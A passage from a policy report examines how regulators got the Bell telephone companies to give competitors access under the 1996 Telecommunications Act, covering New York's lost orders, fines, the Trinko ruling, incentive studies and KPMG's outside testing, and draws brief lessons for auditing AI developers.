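New York offers better evidence because regulators there collected figures. Failure also seemed less likely there than in any other state. In December 1999 Bell Atlantic became the first Bell company to satisfy the long-distance condition, and an independent tester had found that its ordering systems could handle the expected volume.

By then, entrants were already reporting missing notices through "trouble tickets", each of which could cover many orders. Bell Atlantic later gave the FCC the totals, and the daily averages below are those totals divided by the number of days.

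| Period | Orders covered by trouble tickets | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| November 1999 | 33,000 | 1,100 |
| December 1999 | 60,000 | 1,900 |
| January 2000 | more than 86,000 | 2,800 |
| 1–11 February 2000 | 48,000 | 4,400 |
| 12–19 February 2000 | 28,133 | 3,500 |
| 20–23 February 2000 | 18,454 | 4,600 |

Bell Atlantic began selling long-distance service in New York on 5 January. The FCC opened an investigation on 7 February, and four days later the state commission ordered the company to improve its service to entrants. On 7 March AT&T's chairman, Michael Armstrong, asked Bell Atlantic to stop providing long-distance service until it had fixed the problem. Bell Atlantic (2000) refused, replying the same day that "tens of thousands of orders have not been lost" and that AT&T should stop complaining and compete.

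The table covers about 274,000 orders, but it cannot show how many customers had to wait. The FCC called an order "lost" if Bell Atlantic could not find it and told the entrant to resend it. It called an order "mishandled" if Bell Atlantic had received it but failed to send a required notice on time. Bell Atlantic may have connected many of the mishandled orders promptly. The trade publication Channel Futures' *Bell Atlantic's OSS Problems Spill Out of N.Y* (2000) therefore overstates the problem in reporting that the company had misplaced or lost hundreds of thousands of orders. ("OSS" stands for operations support systems, the industry's name for ordering systems.) But late notices still did damage. Armstrong complained that each failure hurt AT&T's brand, reduced its revenue and forced it to repeat work.

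On 9 March Bell Atlantic settled with the FCC. It agreed to pay $3 million to the US Treasury and to report its performance every week, with a company officer swearing to the figures. The main score averaged three percentages: the share of missing notices that Bell Atlantic dealt with within three business days of a complaint, the share of orders that it confirmed or rejected within three days, and the share of finished orders whose billing notice went out within three days. If the score stayed below 90% for two weeks in a row, the company would owe another $4 million. A third bad week would cost $8 million more and a fourth $12 million, although Bell Atlantic could avoid these payments by not signing up new long-distance customers until it recovered. Bell Atlantic had also asked entrants to resend some orders, which its computers could reject as duplicates, so the FCC tracked how often the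 computers accepted them.

Under the state commission's orders, Bell Atlantic owed entrants a further $10 million, which it described as credits to its wholesale customers (Bell Atlantic, 2000). In the same statement, the company blamed "software glitches" and announced new software and more capacity. By 20 June it had met the settlement's standards, and the FCC ended the settlement.

Commissioner Gloria Tristani dissented from the settlement. She wanted Bell Atlantic to prove that it should keep the right to sell long-distance service to new customers. The FCC had warned when it approved the application, less than three months earlier, that a systemic problem with these notices would justify a finding of noncompliance. The settlement contained no such finding, and Bell Atlantic denied any violation.

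### Why poor service could pay

Entrants suspected that the Bell companies had a motive for cooperating slowly. MCI WorldCom had told the FCC before the approval that a Bell company would have an incentive to backslide once it could sell long-distance service. A company that has to sell to its rivals at a regulated price can still give them slow or poor service, which economists call non-price discrimination.

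Nicholas Economides analysed this incentive in *The Incentive for Non-Price Discrimination by an Input Monopolist* (1998). In his model, one company controls an input that every seller needs, and its subsidiary competes with the other sellers. If the company raises those rivals' costs by serving them badly, they sell less and the subsidiary sells more. The company also sells less of the input, but the subsidiary's gain outweighs that loss.

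Randolph Beard, David Kaserman and John Mayo's *Regulation, Vertical Integration and Sabotage* (2001) links price regulation to a monopolist's incentive to give its rivals poor service. A monopolist that can charge rivals whatever it likes can profit from them through the price, so it has little reason to degrade what it sells them. When a regulator holds the price down, poor service becomes more attractive. The low lease prices under the 1996 Act helped entrants but also made them less valuable as customers.

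Suppose, using invented figures, that the incumbent earns $20 a month from a retail line and $3 from a line that it leases to an entrant. Each month of delay in switching a customer to the entrant earns the incumbent an extra $17. Delaying 100,000 orders for three months is then worth 100,000 × 3 × $17, or $5.1 million.

Other economists thought the incentive was weaker. David Sibley and Dennis Weisman argued in 1998 that a local company entering the long-distance market also earns money by connecting its new rivals' calls. If it serves them badly, their customers make fewer calls and it loses some of that income. While its own share of the long-distance market is small, it may gain so little from hindering rivals that it would rather help them. David Mandy reviewed such models in 2000 and concluded that theory alone could not establish whether sabotage was profitable, because that depended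 on profit margins and each company's efficiency.

The example also shows when the sceptics would be right. If bad service drives a customer away from the entrant, the incumbent loses $3 a month for certain but gains $20 only if the customer comes back. Bad service is therefore profitable if more than 15% of those customers return. If the incumbent earned $15 on each leased line instead of $3, 75% would have to return for it to break even. Local service in New York in 2000 seems closer to the $3 case. A customer whose order stalled stayed with Bell Atlantic by default, so Bell Atlantic got nearly all the benefit of the delays it caused.

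On the same figures, delaying an order for three months was worth $51 to Bell Atlantic, so the company would have had to delay about 255,000 orders to recover the $13 million it paid. The trouble tickets covered slightly more, 274,000 orders, but probably not all of them were delayed for three months. If the average delay was one month, the delays would have been worth about $4.7 million, much less than the company paid.

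Delay would have been more profitable if it made customers give up on switching altogether. A customer who stayed two extra years would be worth $408, so 32,000 such customers would cover the $13 million, but nobody knows how many there were. A board member of an internet providers' group told Channel Futures that the penalties were "a drop in the bucket". That probably understated the New York settlement, but it was a reasonable complaint about the FCC's ordinary fines.

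### The size of the fines

The law let the FCC fine a telephone company up to $120,000 per violation, or per day of a continuing violation, to a maximum of $1.2 million, which a continuing violation reached on its tenth day. If the incumbent in the example delayed 100,000 orders for three months and the FCC treated this as one continuing violation, the company could pay the maximum fine and still be $3.9 million better off.

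In May 2001 Michael Powell, by then the FCC's chairman, asked Congress to raise the limit on fines to at least $10 million. He wrote that some incumbents' practices "appear designed to slow the development of local competition" and that companies with such "vast resources" could often absorb the existing fines (FCC 2001). A $10 million fine would turn the $3.9 million profit into a $4.9 million loss. But the company might escape punishment, so with $5.1 million to gain, it would be deterred only if it expected to pay the fine more than about half the time.

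Those chances were fairly good, partly because the FCC had only one year from a violation to bring charges. In *Statement of David H. Solomon* (2001), the agency's enforcement chief told a House subcommittee what used up that year. A harmed competitor might take months to decide that its complaint was serious, and the incumbents' own reports often covered events from many months before. The carrier under investigation held much of the evidence, so the FCC had to ask for it and wait. Some carriers, he testified, used "mechanisms to slow the progress of our investigations", which forced the staff to write to them again. When time ran short, the FCC sometimes had to ask the carrier to agree to an extension, and some refused.

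Powell wanted a longer time limit and the power to award punitive damages to companies that brought formal complaints. A House bill, which Congress did not pass, would have set the time limit at two years and allowed fines of up to $10 million, or $20 million for some repeated violations and for breaches of an order to stop. The trade association CCIA (2001) supported the bill so that companies would not treat fines as "a routine cost of doing business".

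The FCC could in principle get around the old limit on fines by counting separate failures as separate violations. In New York it also negotiated a payment of more than $1.2 million from Bell Atlantic, at a time when it could have suspended the company's permission to sell long-distance service. The limit mattered most for incumbents that did not depend on that permission.

### Obstruction or unready systems?

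Bell Atlantic had an incentive to delay entrants' orders, but the timing suggests that the first delays were not deliberate. The number of orders in trouble tickets almost doubled between November and December 1999, while the FCC was still considering the company's application to enter the state's long-distance market, which Bell Atlantic valued at $8 billion. Angering competitors then could have hurt the application. The increase after January could have been deliberate, because Bell Atlantic had its approval by then, but it could also have resulted from the large number of orders entrants were sending.

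The failure also delayed Bell Atlantic's work in other states. Channel Futures reports that the company took staff and money from Massachusetts, New Jersey and Pennsylvania to repair the New York systems. Tests in those states stopped or fell behind schedule, and Bell Atlantic postponed its long-distance application in Massachusetts. These delays suggest that the company did not plan the failure, since it would probably have kept a deliberate one smaller.

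Bell Atlantic deserves some blame even if nobody there meant to obstruct entrants. MCI WorldCom had predicted that growing volumes would overwhelm the staff who handled orders manually. CompTel (1999), the entrants' trade association, had also warned the FCC about unreliable ordering, while acknowledging that Bell Atlantic had made real progress. Companies usually build spare capacity to avoid losing sales, but Bell Atlantic had less reason to spend money in advance because its rivals would lose the sales if capacity ran out. Such neglect requires no plan and leaves no incriminating memo, but it would look the same as sabotage to an entrant waiting for its notices.

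The settlement's weekly score was therefore more useful than an inquiry into motive, and it let the FCC act without proving intent. Bell Atlantic owed the extra payments if it missed the target, whether the cause was bad faith or faulty software, with exceptions for causes such as strikes or unreasonable conduct by the entrants. The score does not explain all of the recovery, since the company had started changing its hardware and software in February. Motive would be just as hard to judge with an AI developer that had never set up its internal systems for outsiders, because an auditor waiting for an account or a set of records could seldom tell whether the developer was stalling or unprepared.

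### No second remedy under antitrust law

The day after the FCC settlement, a New York law firm that bought its local service from AT&T sued Bell Atlantic on behalf of all customers in its position. The firm alleged that Bell Atlantic filled its own customers' orders first, filled many of its rivals' orders late or not at all, and failed to tell rivals what was happening. It argued that this was illegal monopolisation under the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law. A win would have made delay much more expensive for Bell Atlantic, because successful antitrust plaintiffs can collect three times their losses.

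A trial judge dismissed the case, but an appeals court revived the antitrust claim. The U.S. Supreme Court then ruled against the claim in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004). All nine justices agreed on the result, but three would have decided only that the law firm could not sue, because any injury it suffered came through AT&T.

Justice Scalia wrote for the other six. Antitrust law generally leaves even a monopolist free to refuse to help its rivals. The Court had made an exception in 1985, holding a ski company liable after it stopped selling a joint lift ticket with a smaller competitor, even when the competitor offered to pay full retail price. By giving up profitable sales, the ski company had shown that it wanted to harm its rival. Verizon had never leased network elements voluntarily, so its reluctance to lease them at a regulated price did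 not show a similar motive.

Scalia also doubted that antitrust courts could handle disputes over access, which were technical and extremely numerous. Slow service "might have nothing to do with exclusion", and a court that mistook an ordinary failure for an illegal scheme could discourage legitimate competition. New York and other states had warned that entrants faced "death by a thousand cuts", but Scalia took this as a reason to keep such cases away from general courts, which would struggle to identify each cut.

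Finally, he thought that the regulators had already dealt with the problem. They had investigated, imposed payments and demanded frequent reports, and he called the system "an effective steward of the antitrust function". The speed of the response in New York supports him. But he overstated the case when he wrote that the FCC had concluded that Verizon broke its duties, because the settlement expressly avoided any such conclusion. New York was also a favourable example, since the FCC had called the state's commission one of the most rigorous in the country. Powell had told Congress in 2001 that federal fines were often too low to deter violations. In its own brief, which Rubin (2005) summarises for Congress in *Verizon Communications, Inc. v. Trinko*, the law firm called FCC enforcement "sporadic" and argued that the threat to withdraw long-distance permission was too speculative to deter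 anyone.

Weaker regulation may not have changed the outcome. Thorne, who had represented Verizon in the case, told Congress in 2010 that the ruling did not depend on regulation, because antitrust law had never required a company to start sharing its assets with rivals on newly imposed terms. If he is right, an entrant in a state with a passive commission would have had no better antitrust claim than one in New York.

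In May 2004, James Sensenbrenner, the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, and John Conyers, its senior Democrat, introduced a bill to make such conduct an antitrust violation. The bill did not become law, and entrants still had to rely mainly on the FCC, the state commissions and their own contracts with the incumbents.

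## What made the carriers cooperate, and did competition follow?

The long-distance condition gave the Bell companies a stronger reason than fines to open their networks. GTE and the other incumbent carriers had the same duty to lease network elements, but they could sell long-distance service whether or not they complied. Researchers could therefore compare how incumbents treated the same entrant with and without the long-distance incentive.

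### Who decided whether a market was open

A Bell company had to apply separately for each state. Section 271, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, set four requirements:

- The company had an agreement with a competitor that served homes and businesses mainly over its own facilities or, if no such competitor had asked for access, a statement of the terms it generally offered.
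- It met a checklist of 14 items.
- It would sell long-distance service through a separate affiliate.
- Approval was in the public interest.

The checklist largely repeated duties that the Act already placed on every incumbent carrier, as the U.S. Department of Justice noted in 1999. These included interconnection, loops, switches, resale, space on telephone poles and phone book listings. A Bell company's duties were therefore nearly the same as GTE's.

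The FCC had 90 days to decide on each application. It first had to consult the state's utility commission, which checked whether the company met the requirements, and the Justice Department, which could judge the application by any standard it thought appropriate. The FCC had to give the department's view "substantial weight" but could overrule it. Congress also barred the FCC from adding or removing checklist items.

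Abernathy (2003), in *Separate Statement of Commissioner Kathleen Q. Abernathy*, credited the state commissions' workshops and hearings on prices and ordering systems with laying the groundwork for all the FCC's decisions. Many states had no legal power to make a Bell company pay automatically for poor service, but the companies agreed to such payments because a state's endorsement helped their case at the FCC.

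### Why offer a reward?

The economist Marius Schwartz made the Justice Department's economic case for the condition in an affidavit, *Competitive Implications of Bell Operating Company Entry into Long-Distance Telecommunications Services* (1997). He argued that regulators can usually preserve an arrangement that already works, because they know what normal service looks like. They are much worse at forcing a company to build something new, because nobody outside the company knows how long the work should take, and the company can always offer a plausible excuse for being late. The company does know how long it should take, and a reward gives it a reason to hurry.

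He expected cooperation to weaken once a Bell company had its approval. The company would no longer need to help rivals to win approval, and it would have more to lose by helping them, because they could then offer the same package of local and long-distance service that it had just been allowed to sell. He therefore wanted the FCC to withhold approval until a market was "irreversibly" open, with the new systems working at commercial scale. A period of good service would also give regulators a benchmark for judging the company later.

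FCC staff members Daniel Shiman and Jessica Rosenworcel, who later chaired the agency, compared the reward with other methods in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Section 271 Five Years After the Telecommunications Act* (2001). They pointed out that a regulator must find and prove a violation to impose a fine, while an applicant for a reward has to supply the proof itself. With deadlines, the regulator must guess how long a complex job will take and then decide who deserves more time. Shiman and Rosenworcel cited the FCC's October 2001 deadline for mobile companies to locate 911 callers, from which 31 companies had asked to be excused. New Zealand had left access to private bargaining in 1987, and competition had failed to develop there.

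Shiman and Rosenworcel acknowledged that the reward's value to a Bell company bore no particular relation to the public benefit of an open local market, so the reward could be too large or too small. Congress could offer it only because the 1984 break-up had shut the Bell companies out of long distance, and it had nothing similar to offer GTE.

### Five refusals, then New York

Ameritech, the Bell company for the Great Lakes states, filed the first application, for Michigan, in January 1997 and withdrew it a month later. Between June 1997 and October 1998 the FCC refused five applications, two for Louisiana and one each for Oklahoma, Michigan and South Carolina. The next application was Bell Atlantic's, for New York, in September 1999.

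The Justice Department found great progress in New York but also two important remaining obstacles, the ordering systems and access to loops, according to the summary in the Federal Register (1999). It said the FCC could either refuse the application or approve it on carefully drafted conditions that would require Bell Atlantic to fix the problems before selling long-distance service. The FCC approved the application in December. In February it had to investigate the missing order notices, a failure in the ordering systems that the department had identified as an obstacle.

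After New York, approvals came faster. The FCC's *Federal Communications Commission Authorizes Qwest to Provide Long Distance Service in Arizona* (2003) announced the last one on 3 December 2003, almost seven years after Ameritech's first attempt. By then the FCC had approved applications for the District of Columbia and every state except Alaska and Hawaii, which had no Bell company. The U.S. Department of Justice had concluded that Qwest, Arizona's Bell company, no longer created any material obstacle to competition there.

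The FCC never formally refused another application after 1998, but companies withdrew and refiled 17 over the whole period. SBC withdrew its Texas application on 5 April 2000, filed a new one the same day and won approval in June. Withdrawing and refiling restarted the 90-day clock, so a company could fix a defect without a refusal on its record. The FCC could keep asking for improvements, and the applicant lost long-distance sales with every month of delay.

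### The same entrant, with and without the reward

In October 1996 Ameritech's chief executive, Richard Notebaert, told *The Washington Post* that GTE was different because it already offered long-distance service, and asked, "what's their incentive?" The economist Federico Mini took up that question in *The Role of Incentives for Opening Monopoly Markets*, which compared AT&T's negotiations with GTE and with the Bell companies in the same states.

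The setting came close to a natural experiment. Around March 1996, AT&T asked GTE for interconnection in 26 states. Mini studied 23 of them, and a Bell company also provided local service in all but Hawaii. In the other 22, he could observe the same entrant making similar demands of both companies, under the same law and before the same state commission. All the negotiations in the sample ended in arbitration.

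| | Bell companies | GTE |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T had an approved contract by March 1999 | 20 of 22 states | 13 of 23 states |
| Estimated time to an approved contract | 462 days | 853 days |
| Sued before the law allowed it | 3 of 22 states | 17 of 23 states |
| Offered the smaller discount on residential resale | 3 of 18 states | 15 of 18 states |
| Asked the higher loop price, relative to cost | 5 of 16 states | 11 of 16 states |

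The estimated times include unfinished negotiations, for which Mini knew only the minimum duration. He used a statistical method that treats those figures as lower limits. Leaving these negotiations out would have made GTE look faster by dropping its slowest cases. In the 12 states where AT&T reached a contract with both companies, the average times were 414 days with the Bell company and 657 with GTE.

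Even the Bell companies took an estimated fifteen months on average, although the Act's deadlines for arbitration and approval allowed about ten. Mini found that part of the delay arose because the Act set no deadline for the two companies to turn the arbitrator's ruling into a contract. Some commissions also met the nine-month limit with decisions that left issues unresolved.

The lawsuits were "premature" because the Act let a company sue only after the state commission had approved or rejected an agreement. Courts dismissed 13 of GTE's 17 suits, and GTE withdrew one (Mini could not trace the other three). The suits didn't measurably lengthen the negotiations. Mini thinks GTE may have gained indirectly, by warning AT&T that entry would be expensive and that no contract would be final.

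GTE made tougher demands than the Bell company in the same state but did not get better prices, though its demands may have helped both companies. Where GTE offered a 10% smaller resale discount, arbitrators set the Bell company's discount about 2% smaller, after allowing for what AT&T and the Bell company had asked. Mini suggests that commissions took GTE's demands seriously because it was more willing to sue, and then did not want to treat the two companies very differently. If so, GTE, which had no reward for cooperating, worsened the terms that entrants got from the Bell company.

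### How far to trust the comparison

AT&T paid for part of Mini's research and supplied data. It also had a stake in the findings, since evidence that the condition worked supported keeping the Bell companies out of long distance. Mini's estimates of loop costs came from a model that AT&T and MCI had commissioned, and his dissertation adviser was Schwartz, who had written the Justice Department's case for the condition. These connections matter most for the price comparisons, because the contract dates and lawsuits came largely from legal documents, which are harder to slant.

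AT&T could also have affected the results by negotiating differently with the Bell companies than with GTE. It had a reason to drag out talks with the Bell companies, because an unfinished agreement could hold up their applications to offer long-distance service. But that would have made the Bell companies look slower, so it cannot explain why they were faster. AT&T's price demands did not differ significantly between the Bell companies and GTE.

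GTE's territories were smaller and more rural, so AT&T may have tried less hard there. Mini replies that AT&T usually approached both companies within days of each other. In California and Texas, where the territories were fairly similar, AT&T still reached a contract with the Bell company two and six months sooner than with GTE. That supports his conclusion, but those gaps are much smaller than the 13 months he estimates for the whole sample. Some of the 13-month gap may reflect differences between the territories.

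The hardest problem with Mini's evidence is that GTE was a single company. His statistical tests treat each state as a separate trial, but AT&T and GTE first tried to negotiate nationally, and GTE probably had one national legal strategy. Its suits in 17 states may reflect one decision at headquarters, perhaps by unusually combative managers. Mini found little sign that GTE had been more aggressive before 1996, but he could not rule it out from his figures. He also warns that his figures do not show that the condition benefited the public, since a Bell company eager for approval might have conceded too much.

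Shiman and Rosenworcel found a similar pattern in the number of lines that incumbents supplied to entrants. In December 2000 entrants leased or resold 13.1% of the Bell companies' lines in states where the companies had won approval by October 2001, 4.2% in the other Bell states, and 2.0% of the lines of incumbents not subject to the condition. This evidence is weaker because the approved states included New York and Texas, which would have attracted entrants anyway. Mini tried to allow for such differences by adjusting figures from the end of 1998 for each territory's size, density and prices. After the adjustment, entrants still resold more business lines and had equipment in more exchanges in Bell areas than in other incumbents' areas, but the difference in residential resale disappeared.

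Despite its flaws, Mini's study is the most useful evidence from the Act for anyone designing an audit duty. It compares how two kinds of company responded to the same demand for access. GTE, which had nothing to gain from cooperating, took nearly twice as long as the companies that stood to gain. A frontier developer that can already sell its models likewise has nothing to gain from giving auditors access.

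### After the approval

After approving a Bell company, the FCC could order it to correct a failure, fine it, or suspend or revoke the approval. Schwartz had predicted in 1997 that revoking approval would be difficult and disruptive, and it became harder with every customer who signed up. By August 2001, Verizon reported 6 million long-distance customers and a 31% market share in New York. Stopping the company from signing up new customers was more practical but would hurt it less.

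Regulators therefore wanted a penalty that would work without a new decision each time, and they got companies to accept one while they still needed approval. Verizon Massachusetts' *Massachusetts Performance Assurance Plan* describes itself as "self-executing" and was meant to maintain the quality of service to competitors after Verizon began offering long distance. The state regulator, the Massachusetts Department of Telecommunications and Energy, had adopted New York's measures of wholesale service. The plan set a standard for each measure, a scoring method and the total amount at stake. If Verizon fell short, it owed competitors credits on their bills. The National Regulatory Research Institute's *Issues in Post-Entry Performance Planning* (2001) covers similar plans in New York and Texas.

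In an example with invented figures, a plan requires the carrier to fill 95% of an entrant's orders on time. The entrant places 10,000 orders and the carrier fills 9,000 on time, 500 short of the target. At a credit of $20 for each order short, the entrant's next bill falls by $10,000, and nobody has to investigate why the orders were late.

Whether this stops deliberate delay depends on the size of the credit. If each month of delay earns the carrier $17, as in the earlier example, a $20 credit removes the profit from a one-month delay but not from a two-month delay, which earns $34, unless the credit grows with time. The carrier also pays nothing for the 5% of orders that the standard lets it fill late. And if a plan limits the total at stake, a carrier that has reached the limit pays nothing more for further poor service.

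These plans paid the companies harmed by poor service and avoided the one-year limit that hampered the FCC's fines. They also lasted, and a New Jersey plan that Verizon (2021) published 25 years after the Act still required credits within a month of a report of poor service, a schedule showing how Verizon had calculated them, and interest if they were late. The plans had two weaknesses: the carrier supplied the performance figures, and an entrant got no credit for a problem that the chosen measures didn't cover.

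Federal monitoring was more limited. In most cases the FCC required a Bell company to send it performance data only for the first year after approval. Two of its commissioners called this monitoring "lax" and accused the agency of being "willfully blind" to problems that might arise later (Copps and Adelstein 2003, *Joint Statement of Commissioners Michael J. Copps and Jonathan S. Adelstein*).

Schwartz had predicted that service would get worse. New York's ordering systems did get worse within weeks, although probably not on purpose. The number of lines that incumbents leased to entrants kept growing for more than four years after the first approval, so there was no general collapse. That growth shows that orders were getting through, but not how promptly or at what cost to the entrants. With only a year of federal data for most states, the FCC would have had trouble detecting a slow decline.

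### The rise and fall of leased service

Entrants' share of local lines grew every year until 2005. The figures below come from the FCC's *Local Telephone Competition* (2008). On "fully leased" lines, the entrant leased both the loop and the switch.

| End of year | Entrants' lines (millions) | Entrants' share of all lines | Fully leased lines (millions) | Entrants' lines over cable TV wires (millions) |
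|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 8.2 | 4.3% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2000 | 14.9 | 7.7% | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| 2001 | 19.7 | 10.3% | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| 2002 | 24.9 | 13.1% | 10.2 | 3.1 |
| 2003 | 29.8 | 16.3% | 15.2 | 3.3 |
| 2004 | 32.9 | 18.5% | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| 2005 | 31.4 | 17.9% | 10.8 | 5.1 |
| 2006 | 28.6 | 17.1% | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| 2007 | 28.7 | 18.1% | 5.5 | 8.4 |

The share peaked at 19.1% in June 2005, but that figure is slightly misleading because the FCC began that month to require reports from companies with fewer than 10,000 lines in a state, many of which were entrants. Without these small companies, the entrants' share would have fallen from about 18.3% at the end of 2004 to 16.9% a year later, more than twice the drop in the table. Some of that fall occurred because the FCC reclassified the lines of two of the largest entrants, AT&T and MCI, as incumbents' lines after SBC bought AT&T in 2005 and Verizon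 bought MCI soon afterwards.

Fully leased lines peaked at 17.1 million in June 2004, three months after the D.C. Circuit struck down the rules requiring carriers to offer them. By the end of 2007, their number had fallen by two-thirds. Some entrants negotiated private leases instead, which the FCC counted as resale, but entrants' resold lines rose by only about a million over those three years.

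Many entrants had failed before then. Shiman and Rosenworcel wrote in late 2001 that many were cutting back or filing for bankruptcy, which they thought might explain why growth in the lines supplied to entrants had slowed. They also thought that investors, regulators and the entrants themselves had expected competition much too soon. In Jamison's anniversary volume, Hundt regrets that policymakers did not foresee the boom and bust of those years. Despite the bankruptcies, the number of entrants large enough to report to the FCC rose from 89 at the end of 2000 to 112 two years later.

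### Did leasing work?

Jamison and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argue in Jamison's volume that compulsory leasing and its complicated prices produced years of litigation and did little for competition or innovation. The staff memo for the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Communications and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026) credits a different part of the Act, which removed legal barriers between industries. This allowed cable companies to sell telephone service, and the memo describes competition between technologies that has since expanded to include mobile, fixed wireless and satellite networks.

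Hundt still considers the leasing and pricing rules necessary. Shiman and Rosenworcel, writing while entrants were still growing, blamed the slow progress partly on litigation, conflicting court rulings and disputes over who had authority. On this view, leasing was working until the carriers and the courts undermined it. Matthew Wood of Free Press Action, an advocacy group that favours stronger regulation, says competition between technologies has also been disappointing. In *Written Testimony of Matthew F. Wood* (2026), he calls the Act "a good roadmap for network infrastructure rules" and describes home internet today as a "cable-telco duopoly".

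The FCC's figures support the defenders on one point. Leasing brought competition to households, which entrants had mostly ignored. Entrants' lines to homes and small businesses rose from 3.4 million at the end of 1999 to 20.9 million in mid-2004, about 15% of that market, and cable accounted for only a small part of the increase. Most of these customers probably paid less than before, since few people change telephone companies for the same service at the same price. When entrants lost the right to lease switches, most of this business disappeared within three years.

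But the figures also suggest that entrants who leased lines seldom went on to build their own. Supporters of the Act had hoped that entrants would lease first and build later. Excluding lines over cable television wires, entrants had about 4.1 million lines on their own wires at the end of 2000 and 4.8 million at the end of 2004, while their fully leased lines grew from 2.8 million to 16.5 million. Nearly all the later growth in entrants' own lines came from cable companies, which already had wires into homes.

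Unstable rules cannot be the whole reason entrants built so little, though a defender could argue that nobody would build while the courts kept changing them. The right to lease an ordinary loop was fairly secure, so the lines for which an entrant leased only the loop and used its own switch provide a partial test. These lines grew from 1 million at the end of 1999 to 4.3 million at the end of 2002, then stopped growing. They did not grow after 2005 either, when fully leased lines were vanishing and entrants had strong reason to look for a substitute. Slow cooperation could be part of the explanation, since each of these customers needed a hot cut, but cable and mobile service were also taking the customers that such an entrant would have wanted.

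The critics are right that much of the competition came from outside the leasing system. Between the end of 1999 and the end of 2007, incumbents lost about 51 million lines, while entrants gained only about 21 million. Many of the other lost lines presumably belonged to customers who moved to mobile phones, which had 249 million subscriptions by the end of 2007, or who dropped a second line when they got broadband. Some customers moved to internet telephone services, which the FCC did not count fully until the next edition of *Local Telephone Competition*, so the published share understates competition in the later years.

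Falling long-distance prices do not settle the argument over the Act's effects. The FCC reported in 2003 that the average price of a long-distance minute had fallen from 11 cents in 1997 to 7 cents in 2002. But no Bell company could compete for those calls in its own region until 2000, mobile plans were getting cheaper at the same time, and the leasing rules applied to local service. John Mayo, an economist who also contributed to Jamison's volume, sees large gains for consumers since 1996 but warns that the Act's effects are hard to isolate because it coincided with the spread of the internet and mobile phones.

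Wood's figures are newer but have a similar problem. Using a federal price index that adjusts for quality, he finds that home internet prices have risen steadily since mid-2018 to their highest level since the index was reset in 2006. Mobile prices have mostly fallen, which he attributes partly to stronger competition. This contrast casts doubt on the idea that two wired networks are enough to keep prices down. But it doesn't show that leasing would have kept them lower, because mobile technology may simply have improved faster. A fairer test would compare similar places where entrants could lease at low rates for different lengths of time, and look at both prices and new networks several years later.

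The critics' account fits households better than businesses. Many companies need dedicated high-capacity lines, which a mobile phone cannot replace. A decade after the Act, GAO's *Telecommunications* examined the market for these lines and found competitive alternatives in only "a relatively small subset" of cases.

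## How did the Act's own outside tests and audits fare?

Outside examiners checked the Bell companies before and after they won permission to sell long-distance service. Before approval, state commissions in several states arranged for the accounting firm KPMG to test the ordering systems. After approval, the Act required an independent auditor to check every two years whether the company was favouring its own long-distance business. These examiners resemble AI auditors more closely than the entrants do, because they had no telephone service to sell and only had to find out whether the company was meeting its duties.

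### Posing as an entrant

In April 1998 Bell Atlantic promised New York's state commission that it would hire an outside firm to test its ordering systems. The commission's staff invited bids, and the commission retained KPMG. *Metrics-related testing of an operational support system (OSS) of an incumbent provider* (Salzberg, Scott and colleagues, 2003), a patent on the testing method, cites a three-way agreement among KPMG, Bell Atlantic and the commission. Bell Atlantic probably paid for the test, since it had promised to hire the tester, but the FCC noted that KPMG did not report to Bell Atlantic.

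KPMG and Hewlett Packard set up a pretend entrant. KPMG acted as its operations department, which placed and tracked orders, reported faults and checked bills. Hewlett Packard acted as its computer department and built the link to Bell Atlantic's systems. KPMG used test accounts in telephone exchanges across the state to order the services that real entrants ordered. It deliberately put errors in some orders, and cancelled or changed others after sending them. It also sent orders at 150% of the highest hourly volume that Bell Atlantic had reported, to find bottlenecks.

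Other tests examined Bell Atlantic's operations, including its manuals, help desks and performance figures. Salzberg and colleagues describe checking a carrier's figures by comparing the original records for a random sample of orders with the processed data, then recalculating the published scores. This would expose a miscalculation, but it relied on original records supplied by the carrier.

KPMG needed a lot of help from the company it was testing. The Massachusetts Department of Telecommunications and Energy's *Bell Atlantic OSS Evaluation Project Master Test Plan* (1999), which KPMG wrote for a similar test, assumes that Bell Atlantic will provide staff, documents, office space, security access and customer accounts. It also assumes that KPMG may watch employees at work, see historical data and inspect algorithms that could affect parity, such as the one for managing fault reports. An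 AI auditor might ask for a similar list. Bell Atlantic had a good reason to provide this help while it was still seeking long-distance approval, but even a willing carrier could slow a test. According to Salzberg and colleagues, a carrier might report that its exchanges were short of capacity, and the tester would then have to run several tests in turn on the same accounts.

### Test until you pass

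The New York test took fifteen months and covered 855 items. Each item, which a later report called a "test point", was a question about Bell Atlantic's performance, such as whether it sent out technical documents on time. When KPMG found a serious fault, it issued a written notice called an exception. Bell Atlantic replied and usually fixed the fault, and KPMG retested until it was satisfied. One exception concerned directory listings that dropped out of entrants' orders.

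KPMG raised smaller problems as "observations", and a log from the Massachusetts Department of Telecommunications and Energy shows one that was closed within three weeks. On 23 November 1999, KPMG issued an observation about a mismatch between two sets of ordering instructions. Bell Atlantic agreed ten days later and announced a correction on 9 December, and the log marks the observation closed the next day.

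KPMG called its approach "military-style" testing, or "test until you pass". This suited a regulator that wanted working systems more than it wanted to judge past conduct, but it made the final score look better than the company's first attempts. When a draft report came out in April 1999, Bell Atlantic (1999) said it had resolved over half of the exceptions, so a large share were still open. By September the company was advertising a pass rate of 99.4%, or only about five failures among 855 items. The rate also counted every item equally, although a lost order does far more harm than a late manual.

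Some repairs came too late for KPMG's final report. Entrants needed a trial version of the ordering systems to test new software before using it for real customers. KPMG found that Bell Atlantic's trial version did not match the live systems, so an order could succeed in the trial and then fail for a real customer. An interim replacement matched the live systems, but entrants could use it only during business hours and for at most five days. Bell Atlantic opened the permanent version on 20 September 1999, six weeks after KPMG finished its report and nine days before Bell Atlantic applied to the FCC.

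### How the FCC used the results

In its New York order, the FCC said the best evidence that a Bell company's systems worked was commercial use. Without it, the FCC would consider tests by entrants, outside firms or the company itself. It weighed an outside test by the tester's qualifications, experience and independence, and by the test's conditions and scope. The FCC found KPMG's report persuasive on these grounds, and warned other Bell companies that a narrower or less independent test might count for less.

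The FCC was also willing to excuse a failed test item if later figures looked better. KPMG had found that Bell Atlantic sent final documents on time for only three of the 19 system changes it initiated in the first half of 1999. For August to October, Bell Atlantic reported eight out of ten. The FCC accepted this as enough improvement, although the sample was tiny and KPMG had not retested the item. State staff did check every month that Bell Atlantic's reported results followed the agreed definitions, which made its figures more trustworthy.

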